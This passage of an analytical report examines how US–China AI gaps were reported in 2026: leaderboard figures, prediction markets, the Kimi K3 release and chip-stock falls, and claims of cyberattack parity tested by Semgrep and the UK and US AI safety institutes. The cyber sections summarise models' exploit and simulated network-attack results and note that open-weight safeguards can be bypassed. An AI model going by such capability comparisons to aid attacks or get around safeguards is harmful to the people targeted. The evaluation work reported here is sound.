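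*美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (阮, 2026) appeared a day later on the news site Guancha. Its headline said that America's AI lead over China had fallen to 3%, the lowest in history, but did not mention the benchmark. The article kept the scores and the warnings, and added Lea's view that China's AI industry might not make a profit until 2030. "Lowest in history" is true only of Bloomberg Intelligence's own series. Stanford HAI's Arena percentages for February 2025 were lower, at 1.7% in one edition of the AI Index and 0.4% in the next.

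14ymedio's story named the test and both models but left out the warning that rankings change. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) omitted LiveBench as well as the warning, and called the 3% the "performance gap" between the two countries' top models. The article did quote a Chinese expert on weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use.

Something similar had happened in July, when The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* attributed the 6% to "top AI benchmarks". The full story, reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), names only LiveBench and a ranking in agentic coding. Both the full story and 凤凰网's *中美AI性能差距缩至仅6%* (2026) report that Chinese models "took two slots" in LiveBench's global ranking, but neither gives the total number of slots. LiveBench listed 58 models the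 previous December, so the two slots must belong to a shorter list of top models.

### Why 3% does not confirm 2.7%

China Daily also cited the 2.7% from the 2026 AI Index. Stanford HAI's figure is a share of Arena rating points, whose zero is arbitrary, while Bloomberg Intelligence's nearly identical figure is a share of points on an exam. The two figures also describe different pairs of models, so they don't corroborate each other, although readers who see them both from respected institutions will naturally trust each one more.

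The dates are a bigger problem, because the figures match only if one compares March on Arena with September on LiveBench. Stanford HAI's 2.7% is for March 2026, but Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% early in the year and still at 9% in May.

Confirmation would require both tests to find a small difference between the same models at about the same time. Even then, the finding would cover only chat preferences and exam questions, and CAISI's results suggest that performance on longer tasks could be quite different.

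### What a bet on first place pays for

Bloomberg's clients can consider the 3% alongside everything else they know about a company. Prediction markets tie money to a leaderboard much more directly. Kalshi and Polymarket let people trade contracts on which company or model is "best" or "top", and settle them using Arena's ranking. Each contract typically pays a dollar if the named outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't.

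On Arena's mid-November board, the top two models had 1,526 ± 10 and 1,522 ± 5 rating points, so the lead was 4 points with a margin of error of about 11. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, there was about a one in four chance that the runner-up was the stronger model. The lead implies that the first model would beat the second 50.6% of the time, but a market on the top model would still have paid the full dollar to holders of the first model's contract and nothing to holders of the second's. Both models came from Google, so a contract on the top company would have paid the same either way.

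Such a contract has no outcome for "the models are equal". If two models had exactly the same true strength, chance variation in the votes would decide which contract paid out, and each should trade at about 50 cents. A price near 50 cents is poor evidence of parity, however, because the price would be the same if traders were sure that one model was much better but had no idea which.

Whether a betting contract can end in a tie depends on whether it settles on a model's rank or its raw score. *Comparing Large Language Models*, a guide from the London Stock Exchange Group's analytics team, explains that in November 2024 Arena set a model's rank at one plus the number of models that were statistically better. Several models could share a place under this rule, and the guide shows a group that all ranked seventh for coding. A contract that settles on this rank needs a rule for a shared first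 place, while one that settles on the raw score almost always has a single winner, but only because it ignores the error bars.

A betting contract also has to specify which leaderboard it uses and when it settles. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick ranked second without style control and fifth with it, and Arena's recalculation of Claude Fable 5's ratings in July 2026 could have changed a close result overnight. Traders also have a motive to influence the votes, and Huang and colleagues showed that a small number of votes can change the leader. Arena makes this harder by hiding the models' names and choosing which models each voter compares. The studies of fragile rankings did not look for votes cast by traders.

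### Near-parity for clients

Fund managers and data firms have used Arena to tell clients that AI models are converging. In April 2025 the fund company WisdomTree published *AI's Great Flattening* (Gannatti, 2025), which the broker Interactive Brokers reposted for its customers. Gannatti wrote that Arena revealed "near-parity among top systems", and advised readers to look instead at cost, integration with other software and user experience. The article was part of a series that was to end with a piece on ways to invest in AI.

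Further down, in discussing Arena's leaderboard for image tasks, Gannatti called a gap of 30 to 50 points meaningful, because a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of the time and small advantages add up over many tasks. Both positions are defensible, but an investor needs to know which one applies. By the 30-to-50-point standard, the 39-point gap that Stanford HAI later described as effectively closed would be meaningful.

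The article is also unreliable about the tests. It attributes the ARC-AGI puzzles to the Alignment Research Center, which did not create them, and gives the wrong full name for GPQA, the graduate-level science test. To show that the best models had become hard to separate, it claims that three of them exceeded 90% on GPQA-Diamond, but the highest score in its own chart is 87.7%.

LSEG's guide makes a similar argument more carefully by comparing win rates directly. In May 2023, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1 had won 67% to 92% of their battles against the other three models in the top five. By November 2024, most win rates among the leading providers' models were between 50% and 71%. LSEG concluded that any of the top models "may be" good enough for a given task. The hedge is important because a 71% win rate is still a sizable advantage.

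### What buyers do

An analyst could fairly reply that clients can't wait for a perfect test. They need a frequently updated figure that covers both countries' models on the same questions. LiveBench provides one, and it depends less on taste than Arena and has fewer leaked answers than older exams. Lea's warnings were sensible. His forecast was also about market share, which requires customers to accept Chinese models as substitutes for American ones, even if the models aren't equal.

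Usage data offer a partial check on that. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens each model processes. In the week to 26 April 2026, nine leading Chinese models processed 4.37 trillion tokens and American models 4.98 trillion, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in Open Magazine's *China's open-source AI models challenge US dominance*. China Daily reported that V4.1 Flash alone processed about 85 trillion in the 30 days to 7 October, more than any other model on the service. That is about 20 trillion a week, or about twice the combined total for both groups in the April week.

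These choices were made by people who could easily have picked another model, so they are better evidence on substitution than any exam score. But token counts don't measure how many jobs were finished. Capital Group's *Artificial intelligence U.S. vs. China*, an asset manager's article, points out that a cheaper model may need more tokens to do the same task accurately, which would inflate its count. Low prices also encourage people to run jobs they would not otherwise have paid for, so Chinese usage can grow enormously without an American company losing a customer. And OpenRouter's users, who have chosen a service built for switching, are probably quicker to change models than a bank with a long contract.

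Better evidence would show the same buyer moving the same work from one model to another. Fortune (2026) reported in July that American start-ups and some Fortune 500 companies were quietly adopting Chinese models to control their AI budgets. That is close to such evidence, but it doesn't show how much work they moved. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) described a separate Bloomberg analysis in August that found the top American systems were still more capable and Chinese companies were winning customers on price.

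Capital Group's article predicts that companies will keep the most capable models for work where "a 10% to 15% performance edge matters" and give the rest to Chinese models that are good enough. This prediction fits both reports. If it is right, buyers will treat the models as interchangeable for only some jobs. An investor would then want to know how much of an American company's revenue comes from jobs where the edge matters, which neither LiveBench nor a count of tokens can show.

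## Kimi K3: a first place on a coding leaderboard and a fall in chip stocks

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that immediately took first place in Arena's frontend coding ranking. Chip stocks fell the next day. Many news reports connected the two events, because investors worried that if cheap Chinese models were this good, AI companies would need fewer expensive chips.

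| Date (2026) | Kimi K3 | Markets |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | | AI shares fall after Samsung's results |
| 16 July | Release; first place in frontend coding, third on Artificial Analysis's index | Philadelphia semiconductor index −4.3% |
| 17 July | Headlines about a vanishing American lead | Semiconductor index −1.6%, Nvidia −2.2%, Micron −0.5%, Zhipu −28.5% |
| 20 July | An analyst's $314 billion estimate circulates | Zhipu −19.6%; AI shares rise in New York |
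| 21 July | The estimate grows to $392 billion | AI shares rise again |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes the model's weights | |
| 28 July | | Nasdaq 100 closes 9.5% below its June record |
| Mid-September | Ninth on Artificial Analysis's index | |

### What Moonshot claimed and what others made of it

Moonshot AI wrote in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3's overall performance "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with both.

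The post's test results fit that description. On eight coding tests, K3 beat Fable 5 on three and Sol on six. Moonshot created one of the eight tests, and on that one Fable 5 beat K3 by 76.9 to 72.9. Moonshot ran K3 mostly in its own supporting program, which might have raised K3's scores. But on the one test where the post gives a second result, K3 scored 67.5 with that program and 67.3 with an independent one.

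The comparison may also make K3 look stronger relative to Fable than it is. Fable refuses some requests under Anthropic's usage policy, and in at least one test the software then passed those requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot labelled Fable's column "with fallback", so some of the scores there may partly reflect Opus's answers.

Fortune (2026) called K3 "Fable-level" in its launch-day headline. It reported that Moonshot claimed K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and had "substantially outperformed" Sol. Moonshot wrote this only about a four-task comparison of how well the models optimize GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips.

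Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) concluded that America's lead was shrinking "by the month". It also warned that K3 had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability. James's (2026) headline in Tom's Hardware was accurate because it named the test on which K3 had beaten Fable.

The boldest claim came from Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of Arena, the company that ran the test. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his post calling the release the moment that open Chinese models "have surpassed US models". He based this on the frontend ranking. SiliconANGLE added that the consensus about an American lead of several months was no longer very convincing, but it also reported that K3 was behind both Fable and Sol on Artificial Analysis's index.

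The ranking reached policymakers within a day. According to Benzinga's *David Sacks, Bill Ackman Sound the Alarm on China's Kimi K3* (2026), Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, called the ranking "concerning". He blamed efforts to block new data centres and proposals to require advance regulatory approval of frontier models. The ranking came from votes on web pages, so it is not evidence about the effects of either policy.

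### What the frontend ranking tests

The frontend of a website or app is the part that people see and click on. TechRepublic's *Kimi K3 Beats Claude in Frontend Coding Test* says that models in Arena's test build user interfaces, in categories such as brand and marketing, data and analytics, and design from a reference. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that WebDev Arena, an earlier version of the test, rewarded whatever helps a model make an appealing application that works as the user intended. Its instructions told every model to act as an expert frontend engineer and a great designer.

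K3 scored 1,679 points, Fable 5 scored 1,631 and Sol scored 1,618, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. By Arena's formula, K3 should win about 57% of its battles against Fable and 59% against Sol. The Decoder gives no confidence intervals, but K3's 48-point lead over Fable is probably real, because even if both scores had margins as wide as ±25 points, the margin on the gap would be about 35.

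Three months earlier, Stanford HAI had called the gap between the United States and China "effectively closed" when the American lead was 39 points. Angelopoulos took K3's 48-point lead, which was only slightly larger and on a narrower leaderboard, as a sign that China had moved ahead.

Voters can see whether a page looks good and its buttons work, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the code is secure or easy to maintain. The test also doesn't include finding a fault in a large existing program or designing a database. K3's mixed results on Moonshot's other coding tests suggest that its lead in frontend work doesn't extend to programming in general.

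The gap is far wider in difficult mathematics. The Decoder reports that K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. On Arena's general text ranking, however, Axios found K3 level with Sol. So K3 was close to the best American models on many tests and ahead on a few, but had not surpassed them overall.

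### A sell-off that had already started

AI shares had been falling for at least ten days. Morningstar's *Global AI Stocks Tumble as Samsung Electronics Results Prompt Tech Pullback* (2026) described a worldwide drop on 7 July. On Thursday 16 July, the Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks 30 chip companies and suppliers, lost 4.3%.

Neither of two market reports on that Thursday mentioned Moonshot. In *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026), Reuters interpreted the fall in chip shares, despite a 77% jump in profit at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, as a sign of very high expectations. In its *Stock Market Update* (2026), the financial site Briefing.com pointed to a double-digit fall in shares of the Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix. Briefing.com attributed a 4.4% fall in shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, to a Bloomberg report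 that the Gemini 3.5 Pro model was late.

China AI Dispatch's *The Repricing* puts K3's release in the early hours of 17 July in China, which was Thursday afternoon in New York. Briefing.com described chip stocks as weak throughout Thursday's session, so the fall had begun before the release, though some traders may have seen the news before the market closed.

On Friday morning, Leon and Stamm gave a much simpler explanation in Bloomberg's *US stocks plunge as concerns of 'DeepSeek 2.0' hit chipmakers*, writing that Moonshot's breakthrough had "triggered" the chip sell-off. They reported that the semiconductor index was down 3.9%. It later recovered more than half of that loss and closed down 1.6%. Cherian, Ahmed and Krauskopf reported the closing figures for Reuters in *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades*, along with a loss of about 10% for the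 week.

Friday therefore accounts for about a sixth of the week's fall. Even if K3 caused all of Thursday's and Friday's losses, which is very unlikely, the index had already lost more than 4% between Monday and Wednesday.

Cherian and colleagues listed Moonshot as one of several causes. The others included the Gemini delay, profit-taking, and investors who had borrowed to buy shares and might now have to sell. The semiconductor index had doubled in the first half of the year, according to *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July* (van Doorn, 2026), so there were large profits to take. Choe (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *The sell-off for AI stars worsens, while oil prices keep jumping* that K3 "further shook markets" that had been under pressure for weeks, and that the war with Iran was pushing up oil prices.

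Those accounts are compatible with a real but modest effect. Some later versions were less careful. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, claimed in its headline that K3 had brought down American chipmakers' shares. It then gave the weekly loss of about 10%, but most of that loss came before Friday.

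Asian markets fell harder on Friday. Choe reported losses of 6.5% in Taipei and 4% in Tokyo, and TSMC fell 7.3%. Fortune (2026) added that SoftBank, a Japanese company whose shares investors often treat as a substitute for OpenAI's, lost 9%. These markets opened after both K3's release and Thursday's fall in New York, so their losses could be a response to either or both. South Korea's market, which had been the most volatile that week, was closed for a holiday.

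### How an event study would test the claim

Economists usually test a claim like this with an event study. They estimate how a share would have moved without the news and subtract that from how it did move. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share normally moves with the market, and α is its average return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from earlier data, usually several months' worth, and check whether the abnormal return is large compared with the share's ordinary daily swings.

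A rough calculation for Friday 17 July can set α to zero and try two values of β. The S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, fell 1.0% that day.

| | Actual return | Abnormal return if β = 1 | Abnormal return if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor index | −1.6% | −0.6% | +0.4% |
| Nvidia | −2.2% | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| Micron | −0.5% | +0.5% | +1.5% |

The estimated effect on the index is small, and its sign depends on β. Chip stocks usually swing more than the market, so a β above 1 is realistic. An abnormal return of half a percent is hard to tell from noise in an index that had lost 4.3% the day before.

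This calculation probably understates K3's effect somewhat. Chip companies made up more than a fifth of the S&P 500's value by then, as a wealth adviser told Reuters, so subtracting the market's return also subtracts some of the effect. The calculation also leaves out any reaction late on Thursday. A full study could correct for these problems, but it would still struggle to separate K3's effect from that of the Gemini delay, because investors learned of both within hours of each other.

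### Zhipu's much larger fall

The evidence is far stronger for Zhipu, the Hong Kong-listed company behind Z.ai's GLM models. China AI Dispatch reports that its shares fell 28.49% on 17 July and 19.56% on the next trading day. Over the two days they lost 42% of their value, or about $38 billion. Shanghai's market fell only 3% on 17 July, so a general decline explains little of the loss.

Zhipu's shares were already very volatile before K3. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reported that they fell 45% in the two weeks to 12 June, as the date approached when early investors could sell. Ten days later they rose as much as 40% in one day. Still, the July fall began hours after a direct rival released K3, a better model, so the release is the obvious explanation.

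It is less obvious why K3 frightened Zhipu's shareholders. Goldman Sachs pointed to worries about unstable prices and about how long any Chinese company could stay ahead of the others. A low price is an unlikely explanation, because K3 cost more than Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* (2026) gives average prices of $2.30 per million tokens for K3 and $0.90 for GLM-5.2. Open weights don't explain much either, since Zhipu was itself known for open models.

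A comparison of capability did matter here, but it was with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 rather than Fable 5. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on all eight of Moonshot's coding tests, by as much as 42 to 13. That gave Zhipu's shareholders a good reason to react, whether or not K3 was equal to the best American model.

### The $314 billion estimate

OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet publicly traded, but *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), a story reposted by ChinaTechNews, reported that K3's release coincided with a $314 billion drop in their combined estimated value.

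The figure came from Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the broker IG. IG runs markets in which customers trade on what a company will be worth at the end of its first day on the stock exchange. Sycamore (2026), in *Kimi K3 shock*, gave the workings on 21 July, when the total had risen by another $78 billion to $392 billion:

| | June peak | Before K3 | 21 July | Fall since K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.22 trillion | $1.789 trillion | $1.557 trillion | 13% |
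| OpenAI | $1.75 trillion | $1.322 trillion | $1.163 trillion | 12% |

These are prices of bets with one broker, and Sycamore does not say how much money was behind them. No investor in either company had sold at these values. The two valuations had already lost about $860 billion between their June peaks and K3's release, more than twice what they lost afterwards. K3 didn't start the decline, but it may well have sped it up, since a strong open rival threatens these two companies more directly than it threatens Nvidia.

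The story lost some of its caveats as it was retold. *月之暗面引爆AI交易变局，盘点新格局下的赢家与输家*, 李's Chinese version of the winners-and-losers story, named Sycamore but stated that the shock had caused the $314 billion loss. It did not mention that the estimates were IG's own.

### Whether cheaper models need fewer chips

The case for selling chip stocks has several steps. K3 would have to be good enough to replace American models and cheap enough to make customers switch. American AI companies would then have to earn less and spend less on chips. First place in frontend coding is only partial evidence that K3 is good enough to replace American models.

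The second step was weaker than the headlines suggested. Axios opened its launch story by saying that K3 might rival the best American systems "at a fraction of the cost", but noted further down that K3's price was close to Anthropic's mid-range models. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The Decoder put the cost of a typical task at about $0.94, roughly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and half as much as Opus 4.8.

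Open weights could still lower prices by letting other companies run the model and compete with Moonshot. But nobody outside Moonshot could download K3 until 27 July. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The analyst Max Weinbach told Ji and Pedone, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, that running it well takes racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at $4 million to $6 million per rack. A company that switches to K3 to save money therefore still has to buy or rent Nvidia's hardware.

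Analysts disagreed about the last two steps. Mark Malek of Siebert Financial argued that every free model near the frontier weakens the assumption that AI spending will pay off. Steve Hou of Silicon Data expected open models to lower the prices American labs can charge. If he is right, the labs will have less money for chips, no matter how many people use AI.

Others thought that cheaper AI would raise demand for chips. The fund manager Gary Tan expected makers of AI infrastructure to benefit most, particularly those in networking and memory. K3's design partly supports his point about memory. The model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialized parts, for each token, which reduces computation, but all of them have to be held in memory.

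Both sides' arguments depend on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. Suppose a new model halves the computing needed for each task. If customers run three times as many tasks, total demand for computing rises by 50%. If they run one and a half times as many, it falls by 25%. Demand stays the same if they run twice as many, and a leaderboard gives no information about whether usage will grow by more or less than that.

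Malik Ahmed Khan of the research firm Morningstar called Friday's fall in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft shares "misplaced" because he did not believe American companies would adopt Chinese open models to save money. That seems too strong, since the delivery company DoorDash uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for easier ones, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by InternetUA.

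### The DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025

Investors kept comparing K3 with R1, the model DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. R1 performed close to OpenAI's best public model at a much lower price, and many people concluded that AI would need far fewer chips than investors had priced into Nvidia's shares. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of nearly $600 billion. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss across American technology stocks at $1 trillion.

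Nvidia's fall after R1's release was about eight times as large as its fall on the Friday after K3's release, and it didn't come in the middle of a long slide in chip stocks. That makes the case that R1 caused it much stronger. But R1's weights and test scores had been public for a week by then, so an event study of the two or three days around the release would have missed the fall. The scores alone evidently did not move the market. Over that week, more investors heard of DeepSeek, and their views of what it meant for spending changed.

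According to InternetUA's summary, American technology shares soon started rising again after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth many billions of dollars. The feared cut in spending did not come. Ji and Pedone noted that the largest technology companies had since increased their AI investment, and cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that these companies could spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

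This history is a reason to doubt that K3 would reduce demand for chips, and it may explain why investors reacted less strongly the second time. But it is only one precedent, and Hou thought a second shock could do more damage because companies had built so much more in the meantime.

### What happened to K3 afterwards

AI shares rebounded in New York on 20 and 21 July, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI stocks lead Wall Street higher* (2026) reported. But by 28 July the Nasdaq 100 was 9.5% below its June record, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026), and the next day SK Hynix fell 19% despite reporting a sixfold rise in quarterly profit. A fall after such results again suggests that investors had paid too much for chip stocks, regardless of Moonshot.

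Moonshot soon ran short of GPUs to serve K3. In *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3*, an investment newsletter, Lango (2026) argued on 21 July that this shortage showed how cheaper models can increase demand for infrastructure. The shortage shows that more people wanted to use K3 than Moonshot could serve, but not that total demand for chips rose, because some of those users may have switched from other models.

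K3's high rank was brief too. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story from 15 September, reported that K3 had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. The story presented the drop as a sign that "China's AI lead is fluid", but K3 had never led that index.

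## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: claims of parity in cyberattack ability

In late June 2026, a few weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Wall Street Journal ran a story headlined "China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race". The story compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Z.ai had released with open weights that month, with Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April but offered it only to selected organizations because it could build working cyberattacks by itself.

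The claim mattered for US policy. The Trump administration was restricting Anthropic's newest models on security grounds, and one of them had been offline for more than two weeks. If anyone could download an equally capable Chinese model, the restrictions would hurt American companies and do little to stop hackers.

### From one type of bug to "on par"

The Journal's first sentence was narrower than its headline. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*, which reposted the opening, reports that Chinese systems had matched Mythos only "in some cybersecurity scenarios". Slashdot's *China's AI Matches Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Causing Worry Over US Restrictions* has a longer extract, which cites as evidence the security company Semgrep's finding that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on some tests. Unnamed researchers also said that both models could match Mythos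 at finding bugs "when given further instructions".

Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) describes a test of one type of bug, a missing permission check that lets one user open another user's data. Models searched real open-source applications for it. Semgrep graded them by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's reports that are real flaws) with recall (the share of the real flaws that it finds):

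F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Semgrep's text gives 32% for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but its table gives 28% with Opus 4.8 or 4.7 and 37% with the older Opus 4.6. The 32% may be an average of the two. GLM-5.2 led Claude Code with Opus 4.6 by only two points, in a single run.

The models also ran in different supporting programs, GLM-5.2 in a simple one and Claude in Anthropic's own. Semgrep's specialized program raised Opus 4.8's score to 53%. Semgrep warned that its test was "one task, one dataset, one run" and that open-weight models in general had not caught up. Despite the title of its post, Semgrep had not tested Mythos.

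Other outlets widened the claim. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) began by saying that Chinese models had reportedly caught up with top American systems in cybersecurity, and mentioned "some bug-finding scenarios" only in the second sentence. Mallett (2026) left that limit out of the headline, *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*, but kept it in the summary. By 4 July, a Spanish headline, *Esta IA china ya es igual de poderosa que Claude Mythos* (Miranda, 2026), said that a Chinese AI was already as powerful as Mythos, without mentioning cybersecurity.

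A more accurate headline would not have needed to be longer. De Blasi (2026) used the headline *IAs chinesas avançam em cibersegurança e reduzem distância dos EUA* ("Chinese AIs advance in cybersecurity and narrow the gap with the US") for Brazilian readers.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI distinguishes between finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. An attacker has to do both. It gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview, the first version, was a major advance in exploit development. Anthropic's own researchers had also been most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). So even if GLM-5.2 was as good as Mythos at finding flaws, it could still be much worse at attacking.

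In *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense*, the blogger Zvi objected that many models can recognize a flaw if someone points them to the right code, whereas Mythos could search without such help and combine several flaws into an attack. If the Journal's "further instructions" included such pointers, the researchers had given GLM-5.2 much of the answer.

Two months after its first test, Semgrep did include Mythos. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used 144 confirmed flaws of the same type in four applications:

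| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| Kimi K3 (two hosting services) | 76.3–76.5% | 21.8–24.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.0% | 14.3% |
| Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.3% | 11.7% |

GLM-5.2 found about 23 of the 144 flaws and Mythos found 20, which supports the narrow claim that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Mythos at finding this type of flaw. The margin of error on that gap is about 8 percentage points if the errors are independent, so the test doesn't show which model was better. But Mythos ranked only 15th of 17 on recall, so a tie on this test is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 matches the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

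The comparison was also uneven. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of flaws. Semgrep graded Mythos's reports with a language model but used fixed matching rules for the others. Switching only the supporting program could alter the recall of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by a factor of 6.5. GLM-5.2's F1 score had also dropped from 39% in June to 26.8%.

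Government testers used a wider range of tasks and found GLM-5.2 less capable than Mythos. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. UK AISI agreed for short tasks, but found that on long simulated attacks GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

The Journal had support for saying the gap had narrowed. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, compared with 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2. Zvi rejected the claim that the general gap was predictably shrinking, but the gap in hacking had shrunk.

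### The joint test of Kimi K3

On 23 July, a week after Kimi K3's release, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports two tests of the model's hacking ability.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. Its 41 tasks all involve recent flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens.

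The institutes' text does not give the American average on ExploitBench, which Shen (2026) reported as 76.2% in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
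| Complete network attacks | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

In 41 tasks on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target. A model that succeeded 7% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of scoring zero, so the result doesn't prove that K3 is incapable of it, but K3 is far below the American models' average of nearly half.

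The 44-point gap in ExploitBench scores is also too large to be due to chance. If the tasks are independent, the standard error on a gap between two such scores is at most about 10 points. K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 is within that error, though K3 also got further in the network attack.

K3's one complete attack in ten attempts is harder to interpret, because its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. But The Last Ones has no active defenders, doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms, and contains a deliberately built path to the goal, so most real companies would probably be harder targets.

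### Limits of the comparison

The evaluation was preliminary, and the institutes could run only certain tests because of how Moonshot's model was hosted. They also combined results into an overall cyber score, using the same kind of item response method that CAISI had used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3's score is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' scores are based on more tasks in more areas of hacking. K3's confidence interval is wider because its score uses fewer tasks, but the interval doesn't account for the possibility that K3 would do better or worse at a different kind of hacking.

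The institutes also tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. This is a sensible way to measure ability, because a model that refuses a task gets no credit even if it could do it. The 76% therefore measures what the American models can do. Ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on, so an attacker with a normal account should get much less help.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks. For an attacker, this partly offsets its lower ability, because a closed model that could build a dangerous exploit but refuses to is less useful than a weaker model that tries. The institutes did not test the American models with safeguards on, so their results don't show how much help an attacker would get from each model.

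Better safeguards would have helped less in K3 than in a closed model, because users who run their own copy can modify or bypass them. CAISI had made the same point about GLM-5.2. Moonshot published K3's weights four days after the assessment.

### Lutnick's wider claim

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, cited the assessment to support the much broader claim that K3 remained behind the leading American models and that the United States still led in frontier AI. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the presidential adviser, backed Lutnick and wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop.

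The assessment tests only hacking, not mathematics, science, writing or ordinary programming, so it can't show that K3 was behind in general. K3's first place in frontend coding can't show that it was ahead in general either. Shen kept to the evidence by limiting the headline to cyberattack ability.

Lutnick's conclusion was probably still right. Moonshot itself had said that K3 trailed the best American models overall. Zvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers many kinds of tests, was exactly on the Chinese trend line. Lutnick could have made a sound case from this evidence, but it would have lacked the authority of a new government report.

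He had made a similar claim with better support in October 2025, when CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models. He wrote in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware that DeepSeek "lags far behind, especially in cyber and software engineering". That evaluation used 19 benchmarks but did not include the newest DeepSeek model.

About a week before he backed Lutnick, Sacks had treated K3's leaderboard rank as a reason not to burden American companies with rules. After the hacking assessment, he wrote that America was still ahead and took this as proof that light regulation was working. If a strong rival and a weak one both count in favour of the same policy, the test results can have little influence on the choice of policy.

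The comparison was soon no longer limited to hacking. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026), published on 27 July, opened by reporting that the Commerce Department "maintains that the United States still leads the AI race". The same sentence did not mention hacking and added that China was closing the gap quickly, although the headline described China as already ahead.

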